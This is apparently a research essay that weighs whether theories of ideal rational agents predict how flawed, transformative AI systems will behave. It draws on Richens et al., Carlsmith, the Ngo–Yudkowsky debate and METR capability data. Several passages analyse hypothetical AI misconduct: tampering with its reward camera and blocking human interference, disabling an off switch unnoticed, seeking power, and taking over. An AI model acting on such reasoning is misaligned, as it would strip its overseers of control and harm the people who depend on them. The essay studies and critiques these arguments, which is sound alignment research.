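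Tarsney thinks the prediction is more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility exactly, but his point seems to extend to less perfect agents when power is worth much more to them than their other options. On a scale from 0 to 1, near-absolute power is worth close to 1 to an agent with almost any goal. An agent within 0.1 of optimal therefore has to take the power if its best alternative is worth 0.6, but not if ordinary cooperation is worth 0.95. If a takeover attempt has an even chance of success and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails, the attempt is worth only about 0.5, so even a perfect agent would prefer the option worth 0.6.

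### A theorem that allows for failure

Some conclusions about ideal agents hold for agents that are far from ideal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ has a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality.

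They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and see which way it chooses. Roughly, we might let it succeed either if a door jams at most 30 times in 100 attempts or if the door jams more often than that. The agent's choice indicates which it considers more likely, in the sense that a competent agent has to choose the likelier one. Repeating the question with different numbers narrows down the probability that the door will jam. If the true probability of an event is $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

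$$|\hat p - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound includes the agent's shortfall, so we can calculate how much failure it tolerates. For an event with a probability of one half, it gives:

| Subgoals in sequence | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 90% | 0.02 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode an accurate model of its environment in its behaviour, if its goals are long enough. The bound on the model's error is less useful for rare events. With 101 subgoals and no failures, the model's estimate for an event with a probability of 0.001 may be off by more than 0.004, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

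The formula requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal it covers, but real agents may fail completely at some of them. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers still recovered models of the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

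This is good evidence that one part of the ideal, accurate prediction, doesn't require an agent to be nearly perfect. The evidence doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even when no one could infer anything about the probabilities in its environment from its behaviour. They also caution that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

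The theorem provides little support for predictions about shutdown. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a shutdown that the agent can't reverse. The agent also receives its goals from outside, so the bridge planner could satisfy the theorem perfectly without having any goal of its own.

### Agents that interfere with their rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that near-ideal reasoning leads to catastrophe. It considers an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. In the paper's example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can form two hypotheses that fit all its past experience: it is rewarded according to the number on the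 box, or according to the number the camera sees. It can test them by putting paper showing a higher number in front of the camera.

If the reward goes up, the agent learns that its reward depends on the number the camera records. It then has a reason to take control of the camera and stop people from interfering. Designers can't solve this by giving a reward only when they are satisfied, because the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute that conclusion.

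Their argument depends on several assumptions, which in plain words are these:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts on that understanding.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
- It has such a wide range of possible actions that it can probably find some way to intervene in its reward.
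- It can probably beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares competing with such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo, which defeated the world's best players. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says the agent would eventually compete with people for resources such as energy and win, leaving them none for growing food.

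Nothing in these assumptions specifies how close to optimal the agent must be, and the answer differs between the stages of the argument. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 a step by honest work and has 10,000 steps left. It gives a probability of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the camera is what matters, in which case interfering would earn 1 a step. Testing the hypothesis has an expected gain of

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10$$

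and costs at most one step's reward. An exact maximizer runs the test. But by the agent's own estimate, skipping it loses only about 9 points out of 9,000, so an agent within 1 per cent of optimal may never try.

A defender of the argument could reply that we should judge the agent by the reward it actually receives, since that is what training reinforces. If the camera does determine the reward, honest work earns 9,000 of a possible 10,000 points, and an agent within 5 per cent of optimal has to interfere. This reply is strong when the agent has had opportunities to interfere during training and has learned from the results. If it has never had such an opportunity, its present beliefs determine whether it tries, and they may give it little reason to run the test.

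An agent must be closer to optimal for the theory to conclude that it will go on to compete for energy. If the agent already controls the camera and has a 99 per cent chance of keeping control for good, all the energy in the world can add at most 1 percentage point to that chance. An exact maximizer would still seek the energy, but an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 2 per cent could stop without it. Even that agent would already have taken control of its reward from the people who were supposed to provide it.

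Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways of avoiding the problem and their concerns about each. One way is quantilization, which deliberately makes an agent less than optimal by having it pick at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of actions instead of always taking the best. But Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers too. If most of the top actions involve acquiring power, a quantilizer will usually acquire it. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues instead ask when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward. If designers can remove that incentive, safety no longer depends on keeping the agent imperfect.

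### When becoming more coherent doesn't help

An agent can also come closer to the ideal by becoming more coherent, because incoherence sometimes leads to losses. The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has studied when an agent with nearly coherent beliefs does nearly as well as one with coherent beliefs. They measure an agent's incoherence, for instance by how far its probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones, and ask whether reducing it makes the agent's beliefs better.

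Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The two should add up to 1. The forecaster would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. Together, the bets would lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. We can measure the forecaster's inaccuracy by the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't.

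| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 20 cents | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | 10 cents | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | None | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lowering both probabilities by the same amount makes the forecast more accurate whether or not it rains, even if the forecaster goes only halfway to coherence. Staffel's work shows that, for suitable measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent guarantee an improvement. But the forecaster could also become perfectly coherent by lowering only the probability of rain, to 0.5. This would also remove the sure loss, but it would make the forecast much less accurate if it rains. Training that rewards accurate predictions would tend to prevent this mistake, while pressure that only removes sure losses would not.

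A further problem is that correcting only some of an agent's faults may make its choices worse. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an optimal result can't hold, satisfying more of the others may make the result worse. For example, a monopolist that pollutes a river produces less than a competitive industry would. If a government breaks up the monopoly without controlling the pollution, the industry will produce more, and the extra damage to the river may exceed the benefit to customers.

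The same can happen within an agent. The traveller with circular preferences among three cities loses $150 on every round trip by taxi. Suppose this traveller also has an irrational dread of taxis, so they stay in Berkeley and lose nothing. Curing the dread brings the traveller closer to the ideal in one respect, but they then start paying for round trips.

An AI system might have a similar pair of faults. Suppose it greatly overestimates its chance of disabling its off switch unnoticed, but plans too poorly to try. If training improves its planning before correcting the estimate, the system may try and fail, leading its developers to scrap it. A perfect agent with the same goal would have foreseen the failure and left the switch alone. The system would also have left the switch alone before its planning improved, because it could not have planned an attempt.

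## Whether transformative systems arrive before agents are close to ideal

A system can have faults like these and still change the world. So even if the first three premises are true, the limit reply needs the fourth, that the systems that matter will be close to the ideal. Whether that premise holds depends on whether transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, arrives before agents close enough to the ideal for the theory to describe them. If it arrives much earlier, people will have to deal with transformative AI that the theory doesn't describe.

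Transformative AI doesn't have to be coherent. A million copies of a system that fails at one task in five could transform an economy if people could easily tell which results were bad.

### Preparing for systems that are far from ideal

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued in 2016 that the field should concentrate on prosaic AGI. This was his term for AI that can replicate human behaviour but is built with known methods and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent, and thought that was enough to make it the priority.

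One of his reasons was that researchers could start at once. They could already write training code that might produce such a system if someone ran it with enough computing power. They didn't know every detail of the future design, but he thought this mattered less than it seemed. If the most likely design has a one in four chance of being right, knowing in advance that it is right makes research at most four times as efficient, since researchers could have worked on it anyway. He also argued that the sooner powerful AI arrives, the more likely it is to come from known methods. He guessed that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it took longer.

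Christiano's example of the danger was an organization run by reinforcement learning to maximize its profit. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its computers and the law can restrain it. They lose that control if it becomes much better than people at manipulation and at influencing governments. The system in this example has to be very good at increasing an easily measured reward, but it doesn't have to be perfectly rational. Christiano later agreed that reinforcement learning may produce a system that gets a lot of reward in familiar situations without trying to get it.

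In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith lists the properties that a system needs for his argument to apply:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is accurate enough for it to work out what would follow from gaining power over people or from stopping them switching it off.

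AlphaGo counts as a planner on this definition, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that a planner maximizes expected utility, modifies itself, or has objectives that are simple or the same in all circumstances. A planner could consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. It only has to be enough like a person planning a trip that we can predict its behaviour in the same way.

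Someone who rejects the fourth premise can therefore still accept Carlsmith's argument. But they can't use theorems about ideal agents to support it, because whether a flawed planner resists shutdown depends on how much it would lose by accepting. Carlsmith is also unsure how important planners will be. He expects a wide variety of other AI systems, which may have large effects and help to manage the risk from planners. He thinks developers will probably still move towards planners, because planning is useful for many tasks and may be the most efficient way to automate them. Planning may also emerge as systems become more sophisticated, whether or not anyone wants it.

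### A correct argument about the wrong subject

Before the success of deep learning, Yudkowsky wrote a lot about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improvement helps it find the next. AI then advanced rapidly without recursive self-improvement, because developers trained large networks with far more computing power. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to learn from this.

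Ngo took it as a warning about Yudkowsky's claims for consequentialist cognition. Yudkowsky answered that his earlier argument was correct about its subject, but that something else had happened first. He compared this to a company whose ideas about serving a million users may be right but don't matter, because it fails first when it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

Ngo replied that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant. If someone includes that premise and it turns out to be false, they have made an incorrect argument about the right subject. Yudkowsky accepted this and said people should state such premises openly. He still saw no reason to expect a surprise about consequentialist cognition in particular. He said it was reasonable to expect another revolution in AI, but not to count on one that would bring the benefits people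 wanted. He also said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would advance far beyond the human level, not how it would reach that level.

The fourth premise of the limit reply is the kind Ngo asked for. A theorem about ideal agents can be true but irrelevant to the first transformative systems. Yudkowsky is right that a surprise needn't be pleasant, but this doesn't tell us whether near-ideal agents will come first. The success of deep learning is a modest reason to doubt that they will, because it was a surprise about the order of events.

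Soares suggested that the disagreement depended on two questions. The first was whether AI that doesn't think in the dangerous way could end the period of acute risk, in which someone might cause a catastrophe by building AI that does. The second was whether there would be a fairly long period of less dangerous AI, during which people could learn to align the dangerous kind. He thought much of Ngo's hope lay in a "half-capable" stage between shallow pattern-matching and tightly focused planning, and that Yudkowsky was confident humanity wouldn't pass through it slowly.

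Yudkowsky said that his view allowed for a slow transition, but he later said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI systems could dramatically increase the world's output and people used them to do it. He also thought that no one could get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without the world ending. A less dangerous design might manage this, but he expected a dangerous one to do it first. His pessimism therefore depends on which designs come first, and he offered no general principle that rules out a less dangerous design coming first.

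### What AI systems could do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, it is at least 16 hours, but the 80 per cent horizon is only about 4 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

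If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, the model's odds of success double each time the length of the task halves. The same curve then gives the following horizons:

| Required chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The reliability that users need depends on how serious a failure would be for them. A programmer who can test the result in a minute may gain a lot from a system that fails half the time. A system running a power station without supervision would have to be far more reliable.

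The longest horizons are the least certain. According to METR (2026), researchers had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a constant doubling time doesn't imply steady progress.

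*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new results METR published in November as becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where success required judgment. When the models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

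AI companies have also published figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. OpenAI had also reported in September that its agents were running 3.1 times as much, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean they produced 3.1 times as much science.

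The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80 per cent horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous and impossible tasks. METR's figure is 4 hours, partly because it times tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish up to ten times faster. The fifteenfold gap between 16 minutes and 4 hours is also only about four doublings, which would take 16 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks has been growing much more slowly than the forecasts. If so, the gap will widen.

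Evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that AI could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19, and AI could account for about 7 of the extra 9.

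Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Human researchers also remained in control of the work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

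So AI systems with poor research judgment may already be speeding up AI progress. This makes it more plausible that transformative AI will arrive while systems still have serious faults, although faster progress at one company is a much smaller change than an industrial revolution.

The figures are much weaker evidence of how close the systems are to an ideal. None measures coherence, which requires separate tests, or compares a system's choices with the best it could have made. A success rate may rise because a system knows more, plans better or makes fewer careless mistakes. Poor planning of experiments suggests some distance from the ideal, because AIXI values information for the reward it will bring later. But nobody has measured how much value the systems lose this way, so we can't say how large their ε is.

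### Self-improvement as a bridge

Defenders of the limit reply can accept that early systems will be flawed but argue that the flaws won't last. On this view, a system powerful enough to matter will improve itself or build better successors, and so will soon come close to the ideal. Yudkowsky and Bagiński think it would be harder to prevent this improvement than to build a powerful agent without much optimization in the first place, because developers would need more control over what the agent does.

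A commenter on their argument assumed that it relies on self-improvement being useful for almost any goal. If so, the argument is close to circular, because it takes a conclusion about ideal agents, that they do whatever helps them achieve their goals, and applies it to an agent that isn't yet close to ideal. Such an agent might not notice that it could improve itself, or might lose so little by not doing so that it never acts.

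In a better version of the defenders' argument, people tell AI systems to build their successors. This is already happening to some extent, and it doesn't require the systems to want anything. But the developers then decide what counts as an improvement. If they choose whichever successor does best on research tasks with checkable answers, they will get a system that is better at those tasks. Whether it is also closer to the ideal depends on the second premise, that systems approach the ideal as they become more capable. Self-improvement can speed up progress toward the ideal if that premise is true, but it can't show that the premise is true.

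The argument also assumes that improvements come quickly. Suppose an early system is three redesigns away from being close to ideal, and the first takes four months. If each redesign takes half as long as the one before, all three take seven months. If each instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements are gone, they take 28 months, and early systems have much more time to affect the world. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

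### How long the early stage might last

Another answer is that the time between transformative AI and near-ideal agents will be too short to matter. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's study of Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median estimate for when AI would surpass people at AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

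These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a system that could do all white-collar work might still be some way from ideal. An AI takeover would be the decisive event, and if it happened within a year, the AI would probably have been built with methods much like today's. That would support Christiano's advice from 2016 more than it would support the fourth premise.

The interval between transformative AI and near-ideal agents will be short only if progress is fast *after* transformative AI arrives. AI could match the best human researchers in 2027, and the faults that separate it from an ideal agent could still take decades to remove, especially if they do little harm. Or automated researchers could remove them within weeks. The acceleration measured at Anthropic makes the second possibility more credible than it was, but the measurements cover only the approach to human-level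 research.

### Alignment that has to last

In their third answer, the defenders concede that the first transformative systems may be far from ideal. They say near-ideal agents will follow eventually, and that any method of keeping AI under control will then have to work on them too. A method that relies on a system's poor planning, for example, will fail when its planning improves.

This answer assumes the least about speed. The ideal may be fifty years away, as long as systems do reach it and the future is still undecided when they do. But it also weakens the fourth premise to the claim that *some* of the systems that matter will be close to ideal. That still gives people planning for the long term good reason to study ideal agents, even if they can't use the theory to predict how the first transformative systems will behave.

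The length of the interval determines how urgent the work is. If it lasts for decades, people can study increasingly capable systems, with help from AI, before they have to control a near-ideal one. That is the possibility in Soares's second question. If it lasts for months, people need a method that works on near-ideal agents before they have seen any.

### When early systems or their users decide the outcome

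All three answers fail if something irreversible happens before agents are close to ideal. An AI system that is better than people at hacking, strategy and persuasion could take control even if its preferences about many other things were incoherent. It might then prevent anyone from building a rival. Its successors could eventually come close to the ideal, but the theory wouldn't have described the system that took over.

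People could also determine the outcome by using early AI themselves. A government might use it to gain a military advantage that no one could later reverse, even if the AI had no aims of its own. Or governments and companies might agree to stop development before anyone builds a near-ideal agent. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

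Christiano explained in 2016 why such an agreement would be fragile. If everyone else uses only restrained systems, whoever breaks the agreement gains an advantage, and a few defectors with powerful AI might quickly overtake the rest. An agreement would need some way to detect and stop defectors. Less dangerous AI could help, for instance by monitoring large data centres. That would be one way for it to end the period of acute risk that Soares asked about. If the agreement held, the most capable systems would stay as far from ideal as they were when their developers stopped.

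## Whether the reply can be tested on present systems

Defenders of the limit reply rarely say how capable a system must become before it is close to ideal, which makes their claim hard to test. Suppose researchers measure how often each new system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the rate stays near 20 per cent across six successive systems, a defender can say that the approach to the ideal hasn't started yet. A critic can say that the approach has stopped if the rate instead falls from 20 to 4 per cent over the first four systems and then stays there.

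Neither of them has to be wrong, given the definition of a limit. A sequence of distances from the ideal, $d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots$, approaches zero if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $N$ such that $d_n < \varepsilon$ for all $n > N$. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, changing the first million distances never affects whether the sequence approaches zero. The claim that systems approach the ideal at some unspecified rate is therefore compatible with any finite run of observations, and so is the claim that they don't.

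A defender could make the claim testable by giving a rate. For example, they might predict that the share of circular choices halves each time the time horizon doubles. If the share is 16 per cent for a system with a one-hour horizon, it should be 1 per cent at 16 hours, and a result of 12 per cent would count heavily against the prediction. A defender who can't estimate a rate could still predict that, of two systems from the same training method, the more capable one will be more coherent, which clear exceptions would refute.

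Observations can also make the claim less likely without refuting it. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that systems approach the ideal, and splits that chance equally between an early approach, which tests would already show, and a late one, which they wouldn't. If the tests show no change, they rule out the early approach. That leaves a probability of 1/4 for the late approach against 1/2 for no approach, so confidence in the claim falls from 1/2 to 1/3. All of the remaining confidence is in the late approach, which present systems can't test. By the same reasoning, a defender who says that present systems can't count against the claim can't cite them in its favour either.

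Some defenders answer that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is $2^{-60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$. That is true, but physicists can predict the endpoint because they know the decay rate, and they can use the same rate to predict that about half of a thousand such atoms will be left after one minute. Flight is a better example for the defenders. Leonardo da Vinci correctly guessed that people would fly, centuries before anyone could have said when. However, he had evidence that flight was possible because he had seen birds, and nobody has seen a near-ideal agent.

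### The dispute over advance predictions

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected-utility theory has a record of successful predictions. Ngo asked how much the theory's successes in economics counted in its favour. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. He argued that humans, whom evolution shaped for life on the savanna, could hardly have reached the Moon with only a collection of habits that worked there, so evolution must have produced something more general.

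Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions that people had made with the theory and that had come true, not for evidence in general. Yudkowsky said there were few of these, because people had usually reached the same conclusions earlier by common sense. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, he said, and without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. But the prediction sounds like a story told after the fact, because everyone already knew that people enjoy sex. Ngo agreed that most of a good theory's predictions aren't new, but said that people have still derived a range of new predictions from evolution, and that expected-utility theory should have produced some too if it is equally powerful.

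Yudkowsky then predicted that if developers train a large network until it starts solving many novel problems, it will tend to assign weights to features of outcomes and to the possible ways events could go. He predicted that it will use roughly the product of these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions that had already succeeded.

The forecast still deserves attention, because researchers can test it. Suppose an agent has time for only one of two plans:

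| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60% chance of 10 points (product 6) | 20% chance of 40 points (product 8) |
| Second choice | 60% chance of 10 points (product 6) | 20% chance of 20 points (product 4) |

An agent that multiplies the weights chooses B the first time and A the second. One that always takes the likelier plan chooses A both times, and one that always takes the bigger prize chooses B both times. But Yudkowsky said only that systems would multiply the weights "by default, usually, roughly". He didn't say how many exceptions would prove him wrong, or how many novel problems a network has to solve before the forecast applies. The test also assumes that the agent values points as the experimenters intend.

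Ngo found it strange that the theory had such strong implications for things nobody can check yet but so few for things people can check. Yudkowsky said it has the same kind of implications for both. For instance, it implies that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo answered that any theory can fit what we already know, and that very clever people have badly overestimated how well their theories did so. Yudkowsky replied that theories don't all fit the past equally well when people derive their implications correctly. Ngo said their disagreement was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions about AI correctly.

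Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory when they would be less likely if the theory were false. But his examples don't favour expected-utility theory over its closest rivals. Agents with preferential gaps, and agents whose values each apply only in certain contexts, also want some things more than others and might look for a way around a regulation. Where expected-utility theory makes a sharper prediction about people, as in the Allais paradox, most people do the opposite. Human history is good evidence that evolution can produce flexible planners, but much weaker evidence that those planners come close to satisfying the theory's axioms.

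Yudkowsky also argued that we have to make do with the available evidence. He counted only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and said that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo found it more troubling, with only two examples, that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them. Yudkowsky compared his position to being lost in a forest without a map. He would still try to work out which way was north and walk that way, but with less confidence than if he had a map. Ngo thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so the weaknesses of the theory that made them seem lost were relevant.

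They also disagreed about what sort of theory it is. Yudkowsky asked what new prediction the notion of probability had ever made, and Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, but he thought this would be too easy and would have little bearing on whether such calculations appear inside advanced AI. One commenter was more willing to count them. Much of reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next step, and programs based on it have mastered Atari games. Yudkowsky's caution seems right, because programmers built the equation into those programs. Its success shows that the theory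 helps people design agents, whereas the limit reply is that training will produce such agents when nobody has designed them that way.

In the discussion below the transcript, Yudkowsky distinguished empirical theories such as Newton's theory of gravity from tools such as calculus, which nobody expects to predict a new planet. He wrote that the proper question is how we know a real thing will be close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was definite enough to predict anything outside artificial cases. For example, someone could apply fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows, and it would be hard to say what the theory had got wrong. Ngo wanted advance predictions so that he could tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky's question applies to the second premise of the limit reply, that more capable systems approach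 the ideal. Treating expected utility as a tool like calculus therefore doesn't remove the need for evidence about AI systems.

### Bacteria and heat engines

Another commenter answered Ngo's challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs many chemical resources, including energy, and it can often turn one into another and back. Running both conversions at once would waste energy, like the traveller's round trip by taxi. The commenter predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to every resource so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs.

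For example, suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy, and so does turning B into A. Write $v$ for the value of each resource and $E$ for a unit of energy. If the cell runs both reactions, the values must satisfy

$$v(B) \geq v(A) + v(E) \quad \text{and} \quad v(A) \geq v(B) + v(E)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \geq 2v(E)$, which is impossible if energy has positive value. A cell that runs both reactions therefore contradicts the prediction. So does a cell that runs a longer loop, from A to B to C and back to A, though a biologist looking at one reaction at a time might not notice the waste.

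The commenter extended the idea to uncertainty. An organism that stores a resource such as fat should value the store at a weighted average of its values in the environments that might come next, and it should use the same weights for every resource it stores. The commenter had seen no experimental results on either point and so counted both as advance predictions.

The simple version of the prediction has exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to be able to respond quickly, and it assigns no value to either. The commenter added a second prediction, that when a cell seems to waste resources, biologists will find it doing something useful they had overlooked. One reader worried that this would mean no result could count against the theory. The commenter replied that if biologists investigated such a case and found nothing useful, that would count very heavily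 against expected-utility theory.

Another commenter compared this to the Carnot limit in thermodynamics. A heat engine that works between a hot source at temperature $T_h$ and a cold one at $T_c$, measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of its heat input into work. With temperatures of 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 50 per cent. If an engine seemed to reach 60 per cent, physicists would look for a hidden source of energy. They would abandon thermodynamics only after seeing many such engines or a better theory.

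This is reasonable for physicists because thermodynamics has passed so many tests and they know how to look for hidden energy. Expected-utility theory has no comparable record with trained networks. Another reader pointed out that the Carnot limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor can turn more than 90 per cent of its energy into work without breaking any physical law. We can tell whether a device is a heat engine by examining it, but we can't yet tell in the same way whether a network is the kind of agent that expected-utility theory describes.

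Ngo welcomed the bacteria example and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to make progress. If the prediction holds, it will support the claim that strong selection removes waste. It will give less support to the idea that coherence comes with capability, because bacteria don't plan and so aren't capable in the relevant sense. They have also had billions of years of selection on much the same task of growing and dividing, while networks are trained for far less time on much more varied tasks.

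### A theory that also covers earlier systems

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that is similar to Ngo's. They object to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that present training methods will give AI systems preferences very unlike ours, which will lead those systems to kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they ask for a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about earlier systems. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

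Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because we know a lot about why people bring cookies, and nobody trained the colleague to seem generous. But it does show that when a behaviour fits many possible goals, that fact isn't evidence for any particular one.

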